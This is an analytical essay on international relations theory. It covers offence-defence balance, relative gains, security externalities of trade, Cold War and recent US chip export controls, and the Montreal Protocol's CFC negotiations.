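A state should therefore sometimes make its rival safer. Around 1960, some American defence analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because it would then have less reason to act out of fear. But, as Jervis notes, a better-protected rival is harder to coerce and may rely on its safety to commit other hostile acts.

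States can also divide one large exchange into smaller ones. In the example with S = −100, starting with a trial round at a tenth of the normal stakes lowers the confidence needed from 86% to 36%, because a partner that always cheats will reveal itself while the loss is only 10. But a patient cheat would cooperate during the trial and cheat when the stakes rose, so small steps are most useful if no later step is much larger than those before it.

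Making a breakdown in cooperation more damaging is a less reliable remedy. If mutual cheating becomes worse than being cheated, the game becomes chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down. Jervis's example is Charles de Gaulle, who got his way by threatening to break up the Common Market, which his partners valued too highly to lose.

### Offence and defence

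How much a state loses militarily when it is cheated depends partly on weapons and terrain. In Jervis's terms, the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. One test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. Another is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

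If defence is cheap and waiting is safe, a state that discovers a neighbour's hidden weapons can restore its position at moderate cost. The payoff for being cheated (S) is therefore closer to zero. The payoff for cheating (T) is also smaller, because an illegal lead in arms wins little territory. If the offence has the advantage, the same breach could decide a short war before the victim can rearm.

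Governments act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they can be badly wrong. Before 1914 most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, and once war looked likely each side felt pressure to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if leaders had understood their own technology, Germany and France could both have secured themselves with strong defences, and nobody would have gained by striking first.

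History supports the theory less strongly than this example suggests. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) points out that scholars drew most of their ideas about offensive advantages from the First World War, then used the same war as the main test of those ideas. A theory based on one war can be expected to fit that war, so the test provides little support. The argument that a strong defence reduces the cost of being cheated is still logically sound, but it is much less certain how often this has decided whether states cooperated.

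Jervis's other variable is whether others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor reveals itself when it starts to buy offensive forces. Negotiators also have something obvious to ban. The distinction is often difficult to draw. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Still, most delegations to the disarmament conferences between the wars could agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Fortresses are at the defensive extreme because they cannot move.

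Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Arms races are likely, and even peaceful states may attack first | States still alarm each other, but their needs for security may be compatible |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed | States can be secure without threatening anyone |

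He thought the top right cell, with a strong defence and ambiguous weapons, came closest to describing most periods of history. Nuclear missiles can belong in more than one cell. Land-based missiles can destroy an enemy's land-based missiles, so each side's arsenal threatens the other's. Missiles on submarines are poor weapons against other submarines, so each side can build more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate, as long as neither becomes good at hunting submarines.

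The Washington naval agreements of 1922 show how a treaty's terms can help it succeed, in this case by limiting each side's ability to attack and making both more secure at home. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. The Japanese fleet was then too small to defeat the Americans far from Japan, and the lack of fortified bases made it harder for the Americans to attack Japan.

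At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70% of American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60%. The Japanese spokesman argued that as long as America kept the extra margin, "it was possible for her to attack". American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. Even a Japanese government that cared only about its own safety would therefore have had to count American cruisers as carefully as one that cared about status.

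### When a rival's gain becomes a threat

The cruiser dispute illustrates the idea that a relative loss matters if the rival can turn its larger gain into military strength and use it without too much harm to itself. Powell (1991) made this idea the basis of a formal model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. Scholars had generally explained the quarrel between realists and institutionalists by assuming that states had different preferences. Powell instead explained it by the constraints on states.

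In an example simpler than Powell's model, two states, A and B, each have 10, and a deal would give A 3 more and B 5 more. After the deal, either can start a war in which the winner takes everything and each side loses c in the fighting. If they are equally powerful, each has an even chance of winning. Without the deal, a war would leave each with an expected 10 − c, less than the 10 it already has, so neither would start one.

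The deal leaves A with 13 and B with 15. Suppose that B can turn its lead into weapons that give it a ¾ chance of winning a war. B can then expect ¾ × 28 − c = 21 − c from attacking. If c is below 6, this is more than the 15 B already has, so B attacks. A would then expect only 7 − c, less than the 10 it started with, so A rejects the deal. If c is above 6, B prefers peace and A keeps its 13, so A should accept. A should also accept if B's lead has no military use, because the chances in a war stay even and B cannot gain by attacking, however small c is.

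A wants as much as possible for itself. It turns down a gain of 3 because it expects to lose more later if it accepts, not because it cares how much B has for its own sake. B could promise not to attack, but under anarchy nobody can hold B to that promise once B is stronger.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a blog post, explains Powell's reasoning by comparing it to economics. Economists assume that a firm wants to maximise profit whether it is a monopolist or faces competition, even though it behaves differently in each case. They would learn little by debating whether firms have a taste for low prices. According to the post, a later article by Powell similarly argues that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause, and that a theory should explain how much a state worries about relative gains.

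Anarchy is constant, but the cost of force differs greatly between pairs of states and over time. So even though force is always possible under anarchy, as a realist could reply, Powell has done more than explain why realists are right. Concern about relative gains should be strong between rivals for whom war is a realistic option and close to zero where it is not. A state that valued rank for its own sake would care about the gap in both cases.

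Grieco's evidence from the Tokyo Round fits poorly with Powell's argument. War between the United States and the European Community was hardly conceivable in the 1980s, so on Powell's account the Europeans had little reason to mind if the Americans gained more. If Grieco read their motives correctly, they were worried about something other than force. They could have worried about American leverage in later trade talks, which would still be a concern about what a partner can do with its gains, though not a military one.

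### "Security" as a category

The variables in the repeated game and Powell's model are the size of a loss, the length of a lag, and the cost and usefulness of force, not security itself. Military issues are often unfavorable to cooperation on all of these, which may be why the "security" label predicts so much, but a given military issue may not be.

In Fearon's military example, each of two rivals can refrain from shooting down the other's spy satellites because it knows the other would retaliate in kind. The loss of a satellite is hard to miss, and a state that loses one usually survives to respond. Trade, by contrast, can be dangerous, because a country that depends on foreign supplies may find in wartime that its suppliers have cut it off. Jervis thinks this fear partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

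Fearon also disputes the common practice of modeling each issue as a different game. In his view, states negotiating over arms, trade, money or the environment all face the same two problems, first agreeing on terms and then enforcing them. He recounts that even the political scientist Arthur Stein, who did sort issues by game, put the Soviet-American arms talks in the same class as the International Coffee Agreement, because in both cases each party was tempted to cheat. If the structure is the same, the differences between coffee and missiles have to come from quantities within it, such as how much a state loses when it is cheated and how hard cheating is to detect.

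Three questions about an agreement therefore tell us more than its subject does:

1. Can the gain become military power that a rival could use at an acceptable cost?
2. How large is the exploitation loss?
3. How quickly would the other side see cheating?

Relative gains, the damage from being cheated and the difficulty of detecting cheating are separate risks, and an agreement can carry one without the others. A deal to share an industrial process might help a rival's army even if everyone keeps their word, so inspections would not help. If a hidden breach could be ruinous, detection helps only if it leaves the victim time to act, and inspections intrusive enough to give that much warning may reveal military secrets. Trade barriers disguised as product standards are slow to detect, but a state can withstand years of such cheating.

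If cooperation depends on the answers to these questions, it should vary within security, trade and the environment as well as between them. This prediction is easy to abuse, because someone who knows that a treaty succeeded can always say that the exploitation loss must have been small. Fearon complains that most of the work in this kind of theory goes into deciding what the parties' preferences are, with no agreed method for doing so. A fair test has to draw the answers from things like geography, the technology involved and what inspectors could observe at the time, not from whether governments signed.

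## Trade that strengthens a rival's army

Rival states seldom sell each other missiles, but they often sell each other grain, machine tools and computer chips, and even grain can make an army stronger. A country that can import grain for less than it would cost to grow needs fewer farmers. It can use the freed labor and money for consumption, factories or the armed forces, and the exporter cannot control which. Other goods strengthen the military more directly. A machine tool that cuts quieter propellers improves a submarine fleet as soon as a shipyard uses it, even if national income doesn't rise.

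A security externality is the effect of an economic exchange on the military power of the trading partners. Economists call it an externality because the buyer and seller leave it out of the price. If trade raises a country's income by $100 million and its government spends 4% of any extra income on arms, $4 million of the gain goes to the military. A single $10 million machine that the navy could not get elsewhere may add far more to the country's military power, though it barely changes national income.

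### Allies, adversaries and two blocs

The political scientist Joanne Gowa built a theory of trade on this effect, set out most fully in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). A large country can gain from a tariff because foreign suppliers cut their prices to keep selling there. If two large countries impose tariffs on each other, both end up poorer, so tariffs can be a prisoner's dilemma. Security externalities change the payoffs because a tariff also weakens the other country's army. This makes a tariff less tempting against an ally, whose army would fight on the same side, and more tempting against an adversary, whose army might attack. Free trade should therefore be easier within alliances than across them.

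Gowa expected the difference to be largest when the world has two blocs. During the Cold War, France could quarrel with the United States but could not plausibly join the Soviet side, so American officials could welcome French growth as a lasting addition to Western strength. When there are several great powers, an ally may leave and take its gains from trade with it. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War but entered the war against Austria-Hungary in 1915.

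Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested both predictions in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using trade between major powers over the eighty years from 1905. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and found that allies traded more than the model predicted. The estimated effect of an alliance was large and statistically significant, and it was stronger in the two-bloc period after 1945 than before.

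The post-war estimate is the less reliable of the two. After 1945 the major powers' main adversaries were communist countries with planned economies, which traded little with capitalist countries for reasons unrelated to armies. Alliances also tend to join countries that are alike in other ways, so a model that omits these similarities may overstate how much trade is due to the alliance. A later gravity study of the major powers from 1907 to 1990, which Poliscidata's *Contrasting Theories* summarises, therefore tested alliances alongside similar political interests and shared democracy.

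By 2003, tests of the theory had produced inconsistent findings. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, suggested that researchers had lumped together different kinds of alliance. A defence pact obliges its members to fight for one another, whereas a non-aggression pact only obliges them not to fight each other, so only a defence pact gives a state much reason to want its partner stronger. Gowa and Mansfield (2004), in *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade*, also refined the theory, arguing that alliances matter most for goods with large economies of scale. Both refinements are sensible, but they came after the results they explain.

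### Trading with rivals anyway

In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) concluded that relative economic gains were not very important in Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War or American trade with Japan before the Second. If governments cared about security externalities as much as the theory implies, Britain and the United States should have cut trade with these dangerous rivals well before fighting them. Liberman also criticized earlier studies for counting any tough trade policy as evidence of concern about relative gains, when many such policies aim only at prosperity. Grieco's study of the Tokyo Round has the same weakness.

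Liberman's explanation is partly the same as Gowa's. Both cases come from periods with several great powers, when cutting trade with one rival does little for a state's security because alliances may shift. Refusing to trade can also provoke the rival and increase the threat it was meant to reduce. The end of the American case fits the theory better. The United States restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal to Japan in 1940 and cut off its oil in 1941. It was trying to stop Japanese expansion in Asia rather than to even up the gains from trade, but it began with goods a military could use at once.

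Some trade survives the outbreak of war. *Sleeping with the Enemy* examines seven pairs of states since 1870 and reports that in most cases war had no significant effect on trade between them. Seven pairs is a small sample, and econometric work on a wider set of wars has found heavy losses of trade that lasted for years after peace. But any continued trade between states at war needs explaining.

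The book *Trade in War* explains a state's trade with its wartime enemy product by product, based on how long the enemy would need to turn its gains from a product into military capability and how much revenue the state would lose by banning trade in it.

| | Enemy converts its gains quickly | Enemy converts its gains slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **A ban would cost much revenue** | Trade continues | Trade continues |
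| **A ban would cost little revenue** | Trade stops | Trade continues |

If conversion takes longer than the war is likely to last, the enemy cannot use its gains on the battlefield, so a ban would achieve nothing. In the top left cell, the state accepts some danger now because losing the revenue would damage its security after the war. Only one of the four cells leads to a ban, which helps explain why embargoes between rivals are usually narrower than the realist argument suggests.

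Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, made a more basic objection. A state that fears what its rival will do with the gains from trade has gains of its own, and can spend some of them on arms. Suppose trade brings A a gain of a and its rival B a gain of b. B spends a fraction m of its gain on arms, and A must spend e dollars to offset each of B's dollars, which is Jervis's test of whether attack or defence has the advantage. A then needs to spend emb to stay as safe as before, and still comes out ahead if

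a > emb.

If B spends 4% of its gain on arms (m = 4%) and A must spend one dollar to offset each dollar of that spending (e = 1), B would have to gain 25 times as much as A before A should refuse the trade. If attack is easier than defence, so that A must spend two dollars to offset each of B's (e = 2), the limit is still 12.5 times. A should insist on gaining at least as much as B only in extreme conditions, for example if B spends half its gain on arms and A must spend two dollars to offset each of B's.

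This is Grieco's formula as rewritten earlier, U = V − rW, with r equal to em. A state that doesn't care about rank will therefore act as if it slightly disliked its rival's gains, with a weight of em on those gains. At m = 4% and e = 1, Grieco's k is about 0.04, far too low to block most deals. In Powell's model, where a richer rival attacks, A could not respond in this way.

Morrow's reply works best against the fear that a rival will get rich, and much less well when the traded good is itself military. If a machine earns the buyer $1 million but also gives it a submarine that costs the seller $50 million to track, em is 50, and the seller should refuse even a deal that gives it most of the profit. The seller also has to notice the change and arm in time, so the detection lag matters here as it does in arms control.

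Trade can change how much rivals want to arm. *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2017) models two adversaries that compete for productive resources. Trade gives each less incentive to arm, for any given level of arms on the other side. If they start with a similar mix of resources, both spend less on conflict and enjoy the ordinary benefits of trade. If their mixes differ enough, one may arm more than before, and trade can leave a country worse off.

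### The CoCom lists

During the Cold War, Western governments had to turn these considerations into lists of goods. In 1949 the United States and several European allies agreed to set up a committee in Paris, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to decide what their firms could not sell to communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and every member had to agree to its decisions. It kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses.

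The members quarrelled mostly about the industrial goods. Many American officials wanted to slow Soviet growth in general, reasoning that any income can pay for arms. Britain and France had more trade to lose and wanted to ban only what would help the Soviet military fairly directly. In 1954, after the Korean armistice, the members cut the industrial list heavily at Britain's urging, although the goods they removed had the same uses as the year before.

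The restrictions also depended on how the members viewed the buyer. During and after the Korean War, they restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the distinction in 1957. In the 1980s they gave China easier access than the Soviet Union, which by then looked like the common enemy.

Violations of CoCom's export controls could do serious damage and stay hidden for years. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled milling machines for submarine propellers, and described them on export papers as simpler models. The sales became public only in 1987. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

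### American chip controls since 2022

The nearest modern equivalent is the American attempt to keep advanced chips from China. The United States had been tightening its semiconductor controls since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, and in October 2022 the Biden administration extended them to the chips that companies use to train and run AI. The same service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) attributes this partly to concern that such chips could improve adversaries' advanced computing and military capabilities.

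A chip has no obvious military part, so the rule set two numerical thresholds, one for computing power and one of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. It covered chips that passed both. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon offered China a version that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 the administration rewrote the thresholds to cover it. Nvidia designed another compliant chip, the H20, which the Trump administration banned in April 2025 and allowed again within months.

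A larger change came with the H200, a much more powerful chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made this policy in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Applications to re-export the chips from other countries still faced a presumption of refusal, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

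The licence conditions mix economic and security aims. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the president imposed a 25% duty on imports of similar chips, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer can incur the duty when it enters the United States for testing. Sellers must show that Chinese orders will not reduce the supply available to American customers. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026). This last condition reflects an almost pure concern for relative gains, because it lets China buy more when Americans buy more.

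Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the sales by arguing they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is close to Morrow's argument that the seller also gains and can use the money to stay ahead.

China then proved reluctant to buy. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was already saying that China was rejecting the H200 when the rule appeared. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. A government building its own chip industry has a security reason to refuse imports, because depending on a rival's chips gives that rival leverage over it. So both governments treated the same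 sale as a risk, the Americans because it might make China more powerful and the Chinese because it might make them less independent.

Congress has meanwhile moved towards tighter rules. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). One of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In early December the bill had not passed, and Washington was still considering H200 sales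 case by case.

### Smuggling and Chinese AI

On the day Scott announced his support, his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026). Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls. Lawmakers also worried about Chinese firms that use restricted chips remotely, without importing them, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

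Huang's account of one customer shows how hard it is to check where chips go. Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, where computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections, and Nvidia came to suspect that it was hiding some of the boxes, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department was still investigating.

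Smuggling is evidence that some chips get past the export controls, but also that the controls make chips harder to get, since nobody would smuggle chips they could easily buy legally. It doesn't show how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that they have largely failed. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released strong models despite the controls, and puts the cost to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. China also retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths.

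The test case in 2026 was Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Moonshot considered it comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, as Chris McGuire explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. According to the White House, Moonshot trained it using banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American models. Companies can get such data by distillation, sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers.

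McGuire thinks China is staying six to eight months behind while becoming more dependent on American technology. He argues that distillation replaces only part of the training process and that the rest still needs chips. If the White House is right about Thailand, Moonshot evaded the chip controls, so K3 is weak evidence against the controls themselves. It would instead suggest that they need better enforcement, or that nobody can enforce them well enough. If Moonshot managed without banned chips, the critics have a much stronger case. The dispute is mostly about how good K3 would have been if Moonshot could have bought any chip it wanted, which we can't observe in either case.

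The Cairo Review essay also argues that the leading Chinese AI companies are civilian, have few or no links to the army, and work on civilian uses. This is less reassuring for AI than it would be for tractors, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can be useful for attacking computers as soon as its developers finish training it. Its conversion time may therefore be close to zero, even if they never meant it for military use. The essay more convincingly questions whether the officials who designed the controls gave enough weight to the civilian benefits they were withholding, for example in medicine.

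### Where governments draw the line

The properties of a good limit whether a government can plausibly classify it as a security concern or as ordinary trade. A buyer can convert some goods into weapons within weeks and others only over decades, and a seller can withhold a good effectively only if few others make it. These properties depend on technology and markets, so a change of policy cannot make coffee as useful to an army as a guided missile. A government can find good reasons to classify advanced chips either way, because they are equally useful to hospitals and weapons laboratories and few companies can make them.

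Governments have chosen where to set the threshold within that range, and have changed their minds. In January 2026, Washington stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, although the chip itself had not changed. Nvidia can sell the same chip to a Japanese company without anyone in the Senate objecting, so whether it counts as a security risk also depends on the buyer. In setting a threshold, officials decide how much profit to give up for how much safety, while Nvidia, its Chinese customers and the Senate press for different answers.

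## How rivalry between CFC producers was settled in the ozone negotiations

CFCs have little military use, so governments had much less reason to fear a rival's gains from them than from chips or machine tools. Governments still disagreed for years about how to control CFCs, largely because a few companies made most of the world's supply and almost any rule would reduce some companies' sales more than others'. The Montreal Protocol and its 1990 amendments settled these disputes with a formula for counting CFCs and special clauses, several designed for one country or group of countries.

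### The producers

DuPont, an American company, was the largest CFC producer. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put its mid-1970s share at more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its main European rivals were ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany.

*International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989) gives output figures for the two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12. In 1986 the European Community made 372,000 tonnes, half of what the main Western and Japanese companies reported. The United States made 238,000 tonnes, a little under a third. CFCs are expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies mostly produced them near their customers, but the Community still exported 30% of its output.

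Some CFC producers had operations in several countries, so rivalry between companies was not the same as rivalry between countries. The United Nations Environment Programme, which hosted the ozone negotiations, listed DuPont subsidiaries or joint ventures in the Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico (UNEP 1982). By 1989 Atochem had bought Racon, the smallest American producer. The French government had a direct stake in the outcome because it owned 58% of Atochem's parent company.

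American producers came to the negotiations aggrieved that the United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 while the larger European governments had not. ICI and Atochem had gone on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American companies lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with idle plants, and they could not raise prices in real terms for more than a decade.

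### Caps and cuts

In early 1985 each side proposed rules close to those it already had. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries offered a choice of measures, most of them restrictions on aerosols. The Community proposed a smaller cut in aerosols and a cap on production capacity.

The Commission of the European Communities, the Community's executive, made the case for the cap in its *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985). It argued that restricting aerosols would only delay the problem. If aerosol use stayed level and other uses grew by 3% a year, output would roughly triple before 2030. The Commission also called the menu "commercially inequitable", because countries that chose different options would get different advantages. For example, a country could limit its own use of CFCs but let its factories export without limit.

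The Commission was right about aerosols, but its cap was undemanding. The Community's plants were running at about 65% of capacity, so their output could grow by half before the cap had any effect. The Commission itself estimated that output might not reach the cap until 2000.

In December 1986 the American delegation proposed a freeze followed by cuts of perhaps 95%, as UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records. A domestic lawsuit helps to explain this position. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs, and the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic production. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration knew that without a treaty, only American companies would face a ban.

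The European Community at first wanted a freeze but had accepted a 20% cut by April 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought its position came largely from ICI, Atochem and Hoechst, which wanted to keep their dominance of the market and put off the cost of switching to other products. Benedick (2005) recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the Americans once found an official Community instruction written on Atochem's letterhead. He was not a neutral witness, but company executives often sat on official delegations, and the Americans complained about it at the time.

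The United States sought terms that were, in one respect, easier for Europe to meet than for itself. Equal percentage cuts from a 1986 baseline favoured countries that still used CFCs in spray cans, for which cheap replacements existed. Aerosols took 136 of the 259 thousand tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the European Community used in 1986. The Community could therefore halve its use by giving up aerosols alone, whereas the United States would have to find savings in refrigeration, foams and air conditioning.

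### Did the American position serve DuPont?

DuPont broke with the other producers in September 1986 by supporting international limits on CFCs. European companies suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and that it wanted a treaty to create a market for them.

DuPont had a commercial motive to support limits on CFCs. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were no longer very profitable, whereas DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and only a few companies to have the skill and capital to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont had also spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived this research in 1986, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

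The evidence for a breakthrough in substitutes is much weaker. DuPont had stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s because the candidates were too toxic or too expensive. In June 1986 two of its scientists began a review, which found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and DuPont adopted that policy. When the EPA pressed for a phase-out within ten years, DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, although a company with a substitute ready to sell would have wanted CFCs off the market much sooner.

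DuPont's later progress also suggests that it had no large lead. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a, the main substitute for CFC-12, on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, only months ahead of ICI.

In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may be true, but it is weak evidence that money played no part in the decision, because the company had turned towards substitutes two years earlier. Maxwell and Briscoe also report that a vice-president urged his colleagues to act before a competitor made the same announcement and took the credit.

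The Europeans were right that DuPont saw an opportunity in substitutes, but probably wrong about how far ahead it was. DuPont's interests also don't explain the American position, since the American government asked for deeper and faster cuts than the company wanted. DuPont accepted the treaty partly because it feared stricter rules at home. Its support also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers a competitive advantage.

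As in the Tokyo Round disputes that Grieco studied, that condition may show only that companies did not want to lose customers, even though it looks like a concern for relative gains. The ozone negotiators competed over how to divide the market, but that alone does not show that governments valued being ahead of each other.

### Counting production and consumption

The negotiators had to decide which tonnes of CFCs would count against which country. The Community wanted to limit production. It argued that CFCs could not be emitted if they were never produced, and that a few factories were much easier to monitor than thousands of users. The United States preferred to limit what it called adjusted production, which is production plus imports, minus exports and any CFCs destroyed. In February 1987 the Community objected that this was too complicated, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc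 Working Group* (1987).

The choice mattered because of the Community's exports. A treaty that halved production and limited nothing else would have left the Community with 186 thousand tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. By giving up aerosols, it could have reduced its own use to 123 thousand tonnes and exported the other 63 thousand. To supply those foreign customers, an American company would have had to take CFCs away from American users, who had already given up most aerosols. Countries without CFC factories also had reason to worry, because foreign suppliers could serve their own domestic customers first. One delegate warned that a production freeze would give existing producers a monopoly.

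Limiting only adjusted production would have created the opposite problem for the Europeans. Exports would not have counted toward the exporting country's limit, so American companies could have expanded their plants to compete for Europe's foreign customers.

The final treaty limited both production and consumption, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The production limit kept any country from building a large new export business. The consumption limit gave importing countries their own allowance, which they could fill from any member willing to sell. This definition of consumption also met much of the Community's objection about complexity, since governments needed only national totals and did not have to track CFCs to individual users. Producers could exceed their production limits by 10% of their 1986 output, and later by 15%, to supply developing countries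 or to take over production from other members.

The treaty also let countries choose which CFCs to cut. It limited the group's total, with the quantity of each chemical multiplied by its power to destroy ozone. This helped Japan, where nearly half of the CFCs used in 1986 were for cleaning, mainly of electronic parts, with CFC-113. Japanese companies could keep using more CFC-113 if they cut other CFCs further.

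Japan also worried that a few countries would monopolise the technology for substitutes. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April 1987 session shows that Japan asked for all members to have access to information about it. In response, the treaty included only a general promise to cooperate on research and exchange information.

### Shifting production and the European Community

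A factory that must halve its output may become too expensive to run. Countries with small industries were particularly at risk, since they could lose their last producer and then depend on foreign suppliers. The treaty therefore allowed "industrial rationalization", which let one member transfer part of its production allowance to another as long as their combined output stayed within the limits.

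At first, at least one country in such a transfer had to have made less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986. A small producer could thus close its plant and have a larger neighbour supply its customers, but two of the largest producers could not use the clause to divide the market between them. The 1990 amendments opened transfers to every member, so companies with factories in several countries, such as DuPont, could concentrate production in fewer places.

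The European Community asked the other countries to treat it as a single unit. Separate consumption limits for each of its twelve members would have required the members to track CFCs across borders that the common market was supposed to open. Other countries had reason to fear that some members would stay outside the treaty and supply those that joined. The final text let the members meet their consumption limits jointly, but only if all of them and the Community itself joined.

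### The Soviet plants

The Soviet Union objected to using 1986 as the baseline because its five-year plan included unfinished CFC plants. A limit based on 1986 output would have left it with factories it could not fully use, while its Western competitors kept allowances based on the output of mature industries.

Article 2 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* let a country add the output of unfinished plants to its 1986 production figure. The country had to have begun or contracted for the plants before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature, and provided for them in national legislation before that year. It also had to finish them by the end of 1990, and the extra output could not raise its consumption above half a kilogram per person. The clause does not name the Soviet Union, but a five-year plan fit the legislation requirement well.

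With about 280 million people, the Soviet Union could use roughly 140 thousand tonnes a year under this ceiling. The ceiling did not directly limit exports of the additional CFCs, because the treaty subtracts exports when calculating a country's consumption. But other members had their own limits, which restricted how much the Soviet Union could sell them.

The clause is better evidence about relative gains between states than DuPont's conduct is, because the United States accepted a special allowance for extra production by its main military adversary, the Soviet Union, in return for Soviet participation. It did so even though McDonald suspected that the Soviet Union used large amounts of CFC-113 in military electronics. This fits Powell's argument that states care about a rival's gains when the rival can use them as a threat, since few people could have expected the extra CFCs to change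 the military balance.

### Developing countries and countries outside the treaty

Developing countries used few CFCs and feared that a limit based on past use would keep them behind permanently. Argentina pointed out that industrialised countries had caused more than 80% of the pollution. Industrialised countries feared that production would grow elsewhere while they closed their own plants.

The April 1987 draft exempted countries for five or ten years if they used less than 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms per person, with the exact numbers still to be decided. The final treaty was more generous, allowing a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person to delay each control by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. This gave poorer countries room to grow but also limited how much business they could take from producers elsewhere.

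A country could avoid even this ceiling by staying out of the treaty. Its factories could then sell CFCs, or refrigerators containing them, to customers whose own suppliers were cutting back. The Community wanted to ban imports of CFCs from such countries, and the United States wanted to make staying out unprofitable.

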